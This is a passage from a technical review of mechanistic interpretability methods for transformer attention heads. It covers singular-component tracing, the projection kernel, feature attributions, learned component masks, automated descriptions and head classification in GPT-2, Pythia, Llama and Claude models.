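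The formula is only an estimate, because it ignores how much of each key direction the attended token contains. Suppose $S$ has two components with singular values 4 and 1, and the attended token's projections on their key directions are 0.5 and 4. One earlier head writes one unit along the first query direction, and another writes one unit along the second. The formula gives the heads contributions of 2 and 1. Their actual effects on the score, before the division by 8, are $4\times1\times0.5=2$ and $1\times1\times4=4$, so the formula ranks the heads in the wrong order.

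Keeping only the signal components removes a lot of noise. When Franco and Crovella measured contributions to name movers 9.9 and 10.0 using all 64 components, many middle-layer heads had high values and the known connections weren't visible. With only the signal components, inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 became visible for head 9.9.

#### What the trace found

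They traced 256 IOI sentences, starting each trace from the three name movers. The connections that appeared more than 170 times link 21 heads. Of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, 16 could have appeared in such a trace and 11 did, which gives a precision of 0.52 (11 of 21) and a recall of 0.69 (11 of 16). These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because they count the three name movers that every trace starts from. Without them, the method found 8 of 13 known heads, along with 10 others.

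The others aren't necessarily mistakes. Head 2.8, which isn't in the published circuit, attends to the verb (such as "gave") and feeds both previous-token head 4.11 and inhibition head 8.6. The trace also shows that the right name acquires, in very early layers, the features by which name movers recognise it. Wang and colleagues hadn't identified where this happens. The 12 key directions that head 9.9 uses most often cleanly separate the names in the sentences from the other words.

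To check the connections, Franco and Crovella subtracted the traced signal from the residual stream, or added it a second time, and measured the model's preference for the right name. With a few exceptions, removing a signal weakened the preference and doubling the signal strengthened it. Both edits changed the residual stream very little, and the cosine between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999. For comparison, they made the same kind of edit along an equal number of randomly chosen components outside the signal.

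Each change could be made in the earlier head's output, where it could affect all later heads, or only in the input of one later head. For some connections into name mover 9.6, removing the signal from that head's input lowered its attention score as expected, but the model's answers improved. So an earlier head can influence a later one in a way that doesn't help the model do the task.

The method omits MLPs, so it misses connections that pass through them. It also ignores negative contributions, although Franco and Crovella observed that these help determine when a head does not attend to a token.

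### Which signals cause the attention

Franco and Crovella's 2025 work on attention-causal communication replaced the rules of thumb with a definite question, which their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* sets out. When a head attends to a token, what are the smallest set of earlier parts of the model and the smallest subspace such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those parts hadn't written to that subspace? The earlier parts now include MLPs and token embeddings as well as heads.

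This method uses relative attention, which is how far a token's attention score exceeds the average score of the other tokens. It finds the smallest set of QK components whose contributions add up to the full relative attention, then divides those contributions among the earlier parts of the model and again takes the smallest set that adds up to the total. This division is exact, unlike the estimate in the 2024 method. The resulting signals are causal in the sense that, without them, the token's score would not exceed the average of the others, so the token couldn't receive more than an equal share of the attention.

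Franco and Crovella report that the resulting subspaces have very few dimensions. They also report that the circuits match published ones about as well as circuits found by other methods, which usually require altered prompts or many runs of the model. Again, intervening on the signals changed the model's performance but left the residual stream almost unchanged.

Franco and Crovella also found what they call control signals, which cause attention sinks. In GPT-2 on the IOI task, the control signals are in the attended tokens, and in Gemma-2 2B they are in the receiving tokens. They describe this kind of mechanism as a surprising degree of global coordination across heads. If many heads do read the same control signal, other parts of the model can turn a head towards or away from a sink, so whether it attends to the sink doesn't depend only on its own role.

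#### Smaller circuits

The 2025 method chose the subspace and the earlier parts separately, so a head could enter a circuit together with directions in which it had written almost nothing. In a 2026 revision, Franco and colleagues treat each pair of an earlier part and a singular direction as a separate candidate. They rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight, then remove them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. Most of the signals that remain use only one singular direction. The table shows the average circuit sizes on the IOI task.

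| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, 2026 method | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

(GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so a head that acts at several tokens presumably counts as several nodes.)

The smaller circuits are easier to read, but they may leave out parts that contribute just as much as those they include, because the procedure only identifies a set of signals without which the attention would not have occurred. If ten heads support a head's attention equally and removing six of them is enough to stop it, the procedure lists six and omits the other four.

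Because the method traces each prompt separately, it can show whether a head receives the same information every time, which a diagram of the connections between heads would not show. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for IOI sentences fall into clusters that depend on the order of the names, and the same heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depend more on the wording. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in several languages, the circuits shared many heads, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

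### Comparing whole subspaces

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) return to comparing heads by their weights. They argue that the composition score overemphasizes directions with large singular values. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores singular values and measures how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace another reads from.

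Let the columns of $U$ be 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span everything the earlier head can write, and let those of $U'$ do the same for everything the later head's queries, keys or values can read. The projection kernel is

$$\text{PK}=\lVert U^\top U'\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The angles $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the subspaces share exactly $n$ directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel equals $n$. The kernel ranges from 0 to 64 and averages $64^2/768=5.3$ for random subspaces in GPT-2 small.

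Replacing each head's matrix with the projection onto its subspace, which sets all the singular values to 1, makes the kernel equal to the square of 64 times the composition score. To see how much the singular values can matter, suppose each head has two components, with singular values 10 and 1.

| Overlap between the heads | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| strong write direction = strong read direction, nothing else shared | 1 | 0.99 |
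| weak write direction = weak read direction, nothing else shared | 1 | 0.01 |
| strong write = weak read, and weak write = strong read | 2 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the later head can read everything that the earlier head writes, yet the composition score is low. Neither measure is right in every case. The singular values are part of what the model learned, but a component with a small singular value can still carry an important signal, as happens in the inhibition heads.

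Neither a change of basis inside a head nor rotary embedding affects the kernel, because both leave these subspaces unchanged.

#### How the two measures compare

The two measures mostly agree over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Yamagiwa and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures behave differently for high scores. But part of the drop comes from how the pairs were selected, because choosing pairs that score high on either measure includes many that score high on only one.

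A better comparison uses heads with known roles. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads, mostly following Wang and colleagues, and checked how highly each measure ranks pairs containing these heads. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.25. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how similar two matrices are.

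| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

For queries and values, the composition score does no better than chance. The kernel also had the best average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But this test only checks whether the top pairs contain labelled heads, so a measure could do well even if it pairs labelled heads that aren't connected to each other.

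The results for individual connections are mixed. For queries, the kernel's highest scores include the connection from inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. For keys, they include connections from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads, a type of connection for which Merullo and colleagues found no outstanding component. For values, only one of the top 20 connections joins two labelled heads, and it isn't the one Merullo and colleagues had found, from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads.

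This would be expected if some messages use many directions and others use one or two. The kernel adds up the overlap in all 64 dimensions, so it picks up broad connections, but one perfectly shared direction raises its value by less than 1. Scoring single components picks up narrow connections but can miss broad ones. A researcher needs both methods to find both kinds of connection from the weights.

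#### Heads of the same type, and a hub

Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared the same kind of matrix across heads, such as one head's query matrix with another's. A pair of heads from the same class had a larger overlap than a pair from different classes about 81% of the time. With the composition score, the same-class pair scored higher 79% of the time. Heads with the same role therefore tend to use similar parts of the residual stream, but the overlap is a weak basis for classifying them because same-class pairs are so rare that most of the highest-ranked pairs still come from different classes.

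The kernel was more useful for singling out a head that had no label. In GPT-2 small, many earlier heads write to the subspace that the values of head 4.7 read from, and the keys of many later heads read from the subspace that it writes to. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed from this that head 4.7 passes information on without moving it between tokens. Its attention pattern supports this, since each token attends mostly to itself. It is still unclear what the head contributes, because the residual stream already carries each token's information to later layers.

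## Separating several functions within one head

When heads communicate through one or two singular components, dozens of other components in each head could be doing something else, and a single label for the head ignores them. Elhelo and Geva's relation scores suggest that many heads might have several functions, since 38% of the heads they could classify in GPT-2 XL matched relations from more than one category.

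A head has room for unrelated functions because each of its two matrices is a sum. Suppose a head has only two components in each,

$$W_Q^\top W_K=\sigma_1a_1b_1^\top+\sigma_2a_2b_2^\top,\qquad W_OW_V=\tau_1u_1v_1^\top+\tau_2u_2v_2^\top .$$

Suppose closing quotation marks contain $a_1$, opening ones contain $b_1$ and $v_1$, surnames contain $a_2$, and first names contain $b_2$ and $v_2$. At a closing quotation mark, the head attends to the opening one and writes along $u_1$. At a surname, it attends to the first name and writes along $u_2$. The two functions hardly interfere, because closing quotation marks contain nothing of $a_2$ and so give first names a score of zero, the same as other irrelevant tokens. SVD is applied to the QK and OV matrices separately, so it doesn't show which QK component works with which OV component. The pairing depends on which directions occur in the same tokens,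 as $b_1$ and $v_1$ do in opening quotation marks.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell which of its functions was active. A head can write unrelated results along different directions, so later layers can tell them apart using that head's output alone.

### A head with three behaviors

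HeadVis is an interactive tool from Anthropic for examining how a head behaves on all kinds of text, not just on one task. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku to re-examine an early-layer head that earlier work had studied for its role in line breaking. The head attends from each newline to a previous one, which helps the model compute the length of the line. The tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and on ordinary text the head also attends from the second token to the first. It does the same between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three patterns covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at.

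Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar vectors inside a head, so what look like three behaviors might be one. As a quick check, Luger and colleagues take the pairs of tokens for which the head's output is largest, record its query, key and output vectors, and run principal component analysis on each set to find the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. This is equivalent to an SVD of the recorded vectors after subtracting their mean, so the results depend on the text, whereas the components of the QK and OV matrices depend only on the weights. In this head, the queries, keys and outputs all separated into clusters for years, words and newlines.

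Luger and colleagues use these plots to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Clusters can be far apart along a direction that has no effect on attention. For example, the queries (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are far apart, but they give the same scores if every key has the form (0, *y*). Two behaviors may also differ only along a direction with little variance, which the first few principal components would miss. Here the clusters agree with the evidence from the tokens, so the case for three behaviors is fairly strong. A more direct test would replace the head with three heads, one for each behavior, and check that together they reproduce its output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't carried it out.

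Even a behavior as simple as linking the parts of a year had a limit. In a test of every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the analysis of individual examples had suggested a cut-off.

### Learning which components a task needs

Clusters of queries and keys don't show which parts of the weights produce each behavior. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, look for these parts in GPT-2 small by learning which singular components the model needs for a given task. They decompose the matrices of both the heads and the MLPs.

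#### Folding in the biases

They begin by adding the bias vectors to the matrices, much as Franco and Crovella did for attention scores. Let $\hat x$ be the residual-stream vector $x$ with a 1 placed in front of it, and let $b_Q$, $b_K$, $b_V$ and $b_O$ be the biases. In the notation used here, the augmented QK matrix gives the dot product of query and key exactly:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\hat x_i^\top\begin{pmatrix} b_Q^\top b_K & b_Q^\top W_K\\ W_Q^\top b_K & W_Q^\top W_K\end{pmatrix}\hat x_j .$$

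The augmented OV matrix has one extra column,

$$\text{output}_i=\begin{pmatrix} W_Ob_V+\tfrac{1}{12}b_O & W_OW_V\end{pmatrix}\sum_jA_{ij}\,\hat x_j ,$$

which works because the attention weights sum to 1, so the constant at the front of $\hat x$ survives the averaging. The augmented OV matrix has rank 65 instead of 64, because $b_O$ can point in a direction that $W_O$ can't write. This bias belongs to the whole layer, and giving each of the 12 heads an equal share is a convention. A different split would give slightly different singular vectors.

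#### The mask and its loss

Each component gets a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In a QK matrix, it multiplies the singular value. In an OV matrix, it controls what the component reads:

$$\text{output}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k\,\Big(v_k\cdot\big[m_k\hat x+(1-m_k)\hat x'\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat x$ now stands for the attention-weighted average and $\hat x'$ for the corresponding vector from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. At $m_k=0$ the component still writes something, but something that belongs to the wrong prompt. This keeps the inputs to later layers within their usual range. Ahmad and colleagues don't do this for QK matrices because the altered prompt often produces similar attention scores, which could make a useful component look dispensable.

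The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_m\big)+\lambda\sum_k m_k ,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_m)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_m(y)} .$$

Here $p$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. The other term, an L1 penalty, increases with each component kept. With $\lambda=0.00015$, keeping 1,000 components at full strength adds 0.15, so a component is kept only if it reduces the KL divergence by more than it adds to the penalty.

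The tasks are IOI, gender pronouns ("So David is a really great friend, isn't" calls for "he") and greater-than, in which the model has to complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14.

| Task | Components removed (%) | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3 | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| greater-than | 95.2 | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
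| gender pronouns | 96.8 | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun mask preserves the model's answers best. Ahmad and colleagues also report minimal loss of performance on greater-than, but an exact match of 0.33 doesn't support that. Many endings are correct in this task, so the masked model may often choose a different valid year. An accuracy figure would have shown whether it does.

The masks are sparse only relative to the full model. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 components with non-zero singular values when MLPs are included, so roughly 3,200 remain for IOI, 1,800 for greater-than and 1,200 for pronouns. These are still far too many to interpret one at a time.

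#### Inside the name movers

In the IOI mask, name movers, their backups and negative name movers have the highest average values in their QK matrices. Ahmad and colleagues looked at which tokens individual QK components of the three name movers favour. The table numbers components from 1, starting with the largest singular value.

| Head | Component | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 1 | favours the first token of the text |
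| 9.6 | 7 | favours names over verbs |
| 9.6 | 28 | favours names, especially when first mentioned |
| 9.9 | 1 and 7 | favour the first token |
| 9.9 | 16 | disfavours repeated mentions of a name |
| 9.9 | 51 | favours names that appear early, disfavours their repetition |
| 10.0 | 1 and 5 | favour the first token |
| 10.0 | 3 | disfavours words such as "the" and "and" |
| 10.0 | 6 | favours names and places over verbs and function words |
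| 10.0 | 7 | favours names over verbs |
| 10.0 | 20 | favours the indirect object in 54–59% of cases |

Some of these effects are clear. In head 9.6, the seventh component contributes +3.5 on average for names and −4.4 for verbs. Others are weaker than their descriptions suggest. Picking the indirect object 54–59% of the time is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two names. In head 9.6, the component that Ahmad and colleagues describe as detecting names gives 2.9 to 3.9 for the word "and" but only 2.1 for some repeated names.

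In head 9.9, the sixteenth component lowers the attention score of a repeated name by 2.31 on average compared with its first mention. If this is the score before the usual division by 8, as the formula for head 9.6 implies, the component alone reduces the repeated name's attention weight by only about a quarter relative to the first mention. The component could still matter, since inhibition heads send their signal to head 9.9 and other components may add to the effect.

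Ahmad and colleagues conclude that each head carries out several independent functions. But most of the components in the table help find the right name to copy. Favouring names, ignoring verbs and avoiding repetition are more like steps of one function than unrelated uses of a head, such as linking the parts of years and measuring lines. A mask for one task can only reveal components that help with that task. Attention to the first token may be an exception, because the first component of head 9.6 favours that token in other tasks too.

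The masks also omit components that appear to do the same job as those they keep. In head 9.1, component 26 gives its highest score to the two-digit part of the year in 91% of greater-than prompts, yet its mask value is 0.00003, while component 32 does so in only 73% and has a mask value of 1. Once enough components direct the head to the year, the L1 penalty pushes the mask values of the rest toward zero. The full model may therefore still use a component that has a low mask value.

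#### A pronoun component that makes no difference

The pronoun task shows that an OV component's size and the words it promotes can be misleading guides to its role. The first component of head 11.7 promotes "her", "hers" and "herself", and its singular value of 22 is the largest among the listed pronoun components. Its mask value is close to zero because the head's input contains about as much of the read direction in prompts about men (0.755) as in prompts about women (0.774), so the component can't help the model choose between pronouns. The second component of head 9.7 promotes "his" and "he" and has a singular value of only 9. For this component, the same measure averages +0.115 for men and −0.453 for women, and the mask keeps it.

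Ahmad and colleagues tested whether such components affect the answer by replacing the components' activations with the average for the other gender. This turned 84% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 5% of "she" predictions into "he". Also doubling the singular values raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and with a factor of five both were 100%. Their claim of perfect control therefore depends on amplification. The amplified results show that the directions can push the model towards a pronoun, but not that they normally have that much influence. Without amplification, the components account for much of the preference for "he" but considerably less of the preference for "she".

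### Masks in filter heads

A mask can also show which components carry a piece of information from one prompt to another. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) study prompts that contain a short list of objects and a question, such as which one is a fruit. In Llama-3.3-70B, certain heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the prompt to the matching item. The researchers found 79 such heads by learning a mask over whole heads. When they copied these heads' queries from a prompt with the fruit question into a prompt with a different list and a question about vehicles, the model chose the fruit in the new list. Such transfers succeeded in 86% of 512 examples covering various categories.

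The queries seem to hold a description of what to look for. Sen Sharma and colleagues selected the heads using categories of objects, but transferring the queries also worked for professions (84%). It worked less well for landmarks by country (58%) and almost never for rhyming words (4%). Adding the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle" made the model pick the item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

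They then asked whether the transfer needs the whole query. For each head, they decomposed the QK matrix and learned a mask value $m_k$ of 0 or 1 for every component. The score of a candidate token with vector $x_j$ becomes

$$s_j=\sum_k\sigma_k\,p_k\,(b_k\cdot x_j),\qquad p_k=\begin{cases}a_k\cdot x_{\text{source}} & \text{if } m_k=1\\ a_k\cdot x_{\text{dest}} & \text{if } m_k=0,\end{cases}$$

before division by the square root of the head dimension. The vectors $x_{\text{source}}$ and $x_{\text{dest}}$ come from the end of the prompt that supplies the criterion and the end of the prompt that receives it. Only components with a mask value of 1 carry over the new criterion, while the others keep whatever they were doing. Training rewards the mask for making the model choose the item that fits the copied criterion, so it doesn't try to preserve the model's output as Ahmad's mask does.

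| Components used | Success, objects | Success, professions |
|---|---|---|
| all selected components | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| those in layers below 52 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| those in the filter heads | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Selected components of the filter heads work nearly as well as the full queries. The 86% for full queries includes a gain of seven to ten percentage points from averaging over several versions of the source prompt, which the test of selected components didn't use. The information about what to look for therefore seems to occupy only part of each head's query space, leaving the rest available for other purposes.

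The top row of the table shows that a learned mask can include components that worsen results on new prompts. Removing the components that training had selected in layers 52 and above improved those results. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that these components add noise. Their decomposition leaves out the model's rotary position embedding. This probably matters little for the filter heads, whose queries still work when moved to another position, but it may matter for other heads in the mask.

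### One function with many kinds of input

A filter head looks for fruit in one prompt and actors in another, but it would be odd to call these separate functions. A list of the inputs that activate a head can therefore make it look more varied than it is. Luger and colleagues address this by splitting the attention score among features instead of singular components. They use a dictionary of 10 million feature directions, found by a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. If the receiving token's vector is approximately $\sum_p f_pd_p$ and the attended token's is approximately $\sum_q g_qd_q$, where $f_p$ and $g_q$ are feature strengths and the vectors $d$ are the features' directions, then

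$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j\approx\sum_{p,q}f_p\,g_q\;\big(d_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,d_q\big).$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The head's output splits in the same way into pairs of a feature at the attended token and a feature that the head writes. Unlike singular vectors, the features needn't be perpendicular and can outnumber the head's dimensions, but the quality of the dictionary limits the quality of the result.

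#### An induction head that matches sounds

In a poem, one of Haiku's attention heads attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". An ordinary induction head would need an earlier "gleam" to match. The feature pair that contributes most to the attention score is a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the largest term for the output promotes the attended token, here a newline. The QK matrix therefore does the loose matching, while the OV matrix copies. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

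#### An answer-selection head

The researchers had noticed another head because it picks out the right answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activate it most strongly contain such questions. Principal component analysis did not help separate the head's functions, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

Feature attributions were more informative. In multiple-choice questions, a feature for being about to give the answer interacts with a feature for the correct answer. Different features interact in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers. In all three cases, a token where the model is about to produce some content attends to a token that the model has marked as relevant, and the head copies information from the relevant token.

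This could be one function or several that follow the same template. To find out, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features with similar outputs. The closest were other features that mark relevant content, including some that were almost perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. The key weights therefore map features that are distinct in the rest of the model to nearly the same key. In the same test on the line-width head's years behavior, the closest features were all about years.

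The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They have examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. If they are right, splitting the head into singular components would be misleading, because many components would describe fragments of one function.

#### A head that looks for the odd one out

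In one middle-layer head, the query and key tokens with the highest average attention are mostly names of places, with some people and teams. The head attends from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid, which suggests that it doesn't simply connect related names. Luger and colleagues therefore tested it on 185 generated sentences, each saying that five cities are in the same country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

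The effect comes from the query and key weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.17 after subtracting the averages. After the query and key projections, the mean cosine between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is 0.01. The head therefore lowers the attention scores of cities similar to the country, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score.

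The head is much harder to understand on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied features of Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. A mismatch between countries therefore explains part of the attention, but the attention was higher for Ivory Coast than for most other countries. Many other examples don't fit the pattern at all. Despite the 98% result, Luger and colleagues claim to have found only one part of what the head does with places.

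### Describing components automatically

All this takes a good deal of manual work for each head. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, try to automate it with a method developed for sparse autoencoder features. In each of the 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B, they take the three components with the largest singular values in the QK matrix and in the OV matrix. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, they treat its positive and negative directions as separate features. This gives 12,288 directions to describe.

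For each direction, they scan five million tokens of text to find the 16 examples that most activate that direction, and a language model writes a description based on them. They score the description by how well it identifies the 8 activating examples in a set of 28. The F1 score is 1 if the description picks out exactly those 8.

The second QK component of head 11.25 is one of the clearest cases. Its query direction is described as relating to words for celebrating festivals, and its key direction to months, holidays and seasonal events. One of the head's read directions is described as relating to Christmas, and another to pumpkin spice and Halloween. In one example, the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", which would help the model treat the pumpkin as a decoration rather than a vegetable. The head also has components for what Cho and colleagues call "position localization", so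 the label "Halloween head" would be incomplete.

#### Do the descriptions mean anything?

Many descriptions have high scores, including several above 0.9 among the published examples, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Cho and colleagues cite studies by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues (both 2026), which found that automatic methods produce plausible descriptions even of random features. The scoring also makes low values look better than they are. Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the score for random prediction, but a judge who answered "yes" to all 28 examples would score 0.44.

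They accept that high scores can't show that the singular vectors are worth interpreting. But they argue that the vectors matter regardless of the scores, because they are significant directions of the attention weights. They support this by setting the singular value of the festival component in head 11.25 to zero, which disrupts the head's attention between the pumpkin and Halloween words.

This answers only half of the objection. An important direction can still have a wrong description, and removing a strong component would change attention whatever the component represents. The useful evidence is that the change affects the words the description names. Cho and colleagues illustrate this with individual texts for four heads, too few to tell how often descriptions are right. A better control would be to rotate the singular vectors at random, as Franco and colleagues did in their sparsity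 test, and describe the rotated directions in the same way. If the original directions scored higher than the rotated ones, the difference would be due to what the model had learned.

Many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may represent abstract functions that a description of words can't capture, but some may have no single meaning. They acknowledge that one singular vector can mix several features and that one feature can span several vectors.

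#### Are the top three the right ones?

Choosing components by singular value may also miss the ones that drive attention, since the largest contributions in Pythia-160M often came from components with very small singular values. Ahmad's masks support this. In head 9.6, component 28 has the highest of the three published mask values (0.97), while the first component has 0.53 and mostly favours the start of the text. Keeping only the three components with the largest singular values would also leave out the sixteenth and fifty-first components of head 9.9.

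The top components may also reflect something many heads have in common. Cho and colleagues estimated how much information each of 800 words carries by measuring how far the word shifts the model's answers to 150 questions. Words that carry more information, such as the names of famous people, tend to have more of the top three key directions and read directions. This tendency holds across heads in general, so it is little help in identifying what any one head does.

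The test on head 11.25 shows that its second component matters for at least some texts, but not that the other 61 components, which nobody has described, matter less. Llama uses rotary embedding, but Cho and colleagues decompose the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so their descriptions strictly apply only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself.

### Placing heads in a continuous space

Cho and colleagues also want to replace lists of head types with a space in which similar heads lie close together. They represent each head by the query and key directions of its first QK component and measure the distance between two heads as

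$$\big\lVert\lambda_1q_1k_1^\top-\lambda_1'q_1'k_1'^\top\big\rVert ,$$

using the Frobenius norm. Here $\lambda_1$, $q_1$ and $k_1$ are the singular value, query direction and key direction of one head's first component, and the primes mark the other head.

If the distance between heads reflects function, nearby heads should attend to similar tokens. Cho and colleagues compared this distance with the similarity of the heads' attention scores on 256 texts and found a slight correlation in the expected negative direction. They stress that it is statistically significant, but with 130,816 pairs of heads, even a correlation of 0.006 would be significant at the 5% level if one treats the pairs as independent. They suspect that the correlation is small because different layers represent information differently.

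The formula itself offers another explanation. Expanding the square gives

$$\text{distance}^2=\lambda_1^2+\lambda_1'^2-2\lambda_1\lambda_1'\,(q_1\cdot q_1')(k_1\cdot k_1').$$

Unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so for most pairs the last term is close to zero and the distance depends only on the two singular values. Two unrelated heads with singular values of 2 are 2.83 apart. Two heads with singular values of 5 are 3.08 apart even if their query directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and so do their key directions, so by this measure they are less alike than the unrelated pair. Dividing by the singular values would remove this problem, but the space would still represent each head by a single component and leave out any other functions the head has.

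## Sorting all the heads of a model into categories

Researchers who want an overview of a whole model usually sort its heads into a handful of categories. A single detector isn't enough for this, because it scores heads for only one role. To place every head, researchers must choose a set of roles, score each head for all of them, set thresholds, and decide how to classify heads that pass more than one threshold or none.

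Each of these choices affects the result. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) scores heads by a selectivity ratio and counts a head as previous-token only if that is its best class, so no head gets two labels. Under this rule, 13 of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B are previous-token heads with a minimum ratio of 50, and 8 are with a minimum of 100. The clearest cases qualify under either threshold, and the top head has a ratio of 98 million. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) lets a head qualify for more than one class, and in four Pythia models between 2% and 12% of heads qualified for exactly two.

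### Sorting heads by the predictions they affect

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, sorted the 16 heads of a small language model that has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. (This is not the group that traced the IOI circuit.) They replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset and, from 100,000 samples of training text, collected the 1,000 predictions that suffered most. A program then checked each of these predictions against four patterns, in this order:

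1. *Induction.* The next token completes a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and the head attends most to the token that a previous-token head or an induction head should attend to.
2. *Bracket matching.* The next token closes something that an earlier token opened. This includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither" and "nor".
3. *Skip n-gram.* The tokens match a prepared list of phrases with gaps, such as "prevent ... from".
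4. *n-gram.* The stretch of text from the most attended token to the next token occurs in at least two of the collected examples.

A head's category is the pattern that explains the largest share of its examples, even if that share is small. A head with 30% bracket matching, 20% n-grams, 10% skip n-grams and 40% unexplained examples would count as a bracket head. Heads 1.5 and 0.7 both count as bracket heads, although bracket matching explains 98% of the examples for head 1.5 and only 23% for head 0.7. The researchers looked through the unexplained examples for head 0.7 by hand and found that many also involved brackets or other delimiters.

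The last pattern is easy to satisfy. If a head attends most to the current token, the stretch of text is only two tokens long, and many common pairs of tokens will occur twice in 1,000 examples. The order of the checks also matters, because bracket matching is a special case of a skip n-gram. If the list of phrases had been longer and the two checks had been reversed, the bracket heads would have been classified as skip n-gram heads.

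| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| previous-token | 0.1, 0.4 | attend to the previous token |
| current-token | 0.5 | attends almost entirely to the current token |
| induction | 1.6, 1.7 | continue repeated sequences |
| multigram | 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 to 1.5 | help predict memorised sequences, with or without gaps |

The multigram class consists of the 11 heads, out of 16, that don't belong to the other three classes. These heads do have something in common, since removing them mostly harms the prediction of common sequences. The current-token head gets its label only from where it attends, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues don't fully understand its role.

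#### Heads that develop alike

They then checked the classes against a measurement that uses neither attention patterns nor lists of phrases. The *local learning coefficient* measures how finely tuned a model's weights are. To estimate it, one lets the weights drift at random near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and multiplies the average rise in loss by a constant (30 in this study). The *refined* version lets only the weights of one component, such as a single head, drift, and can measure the loss on one kind of text, such as code.

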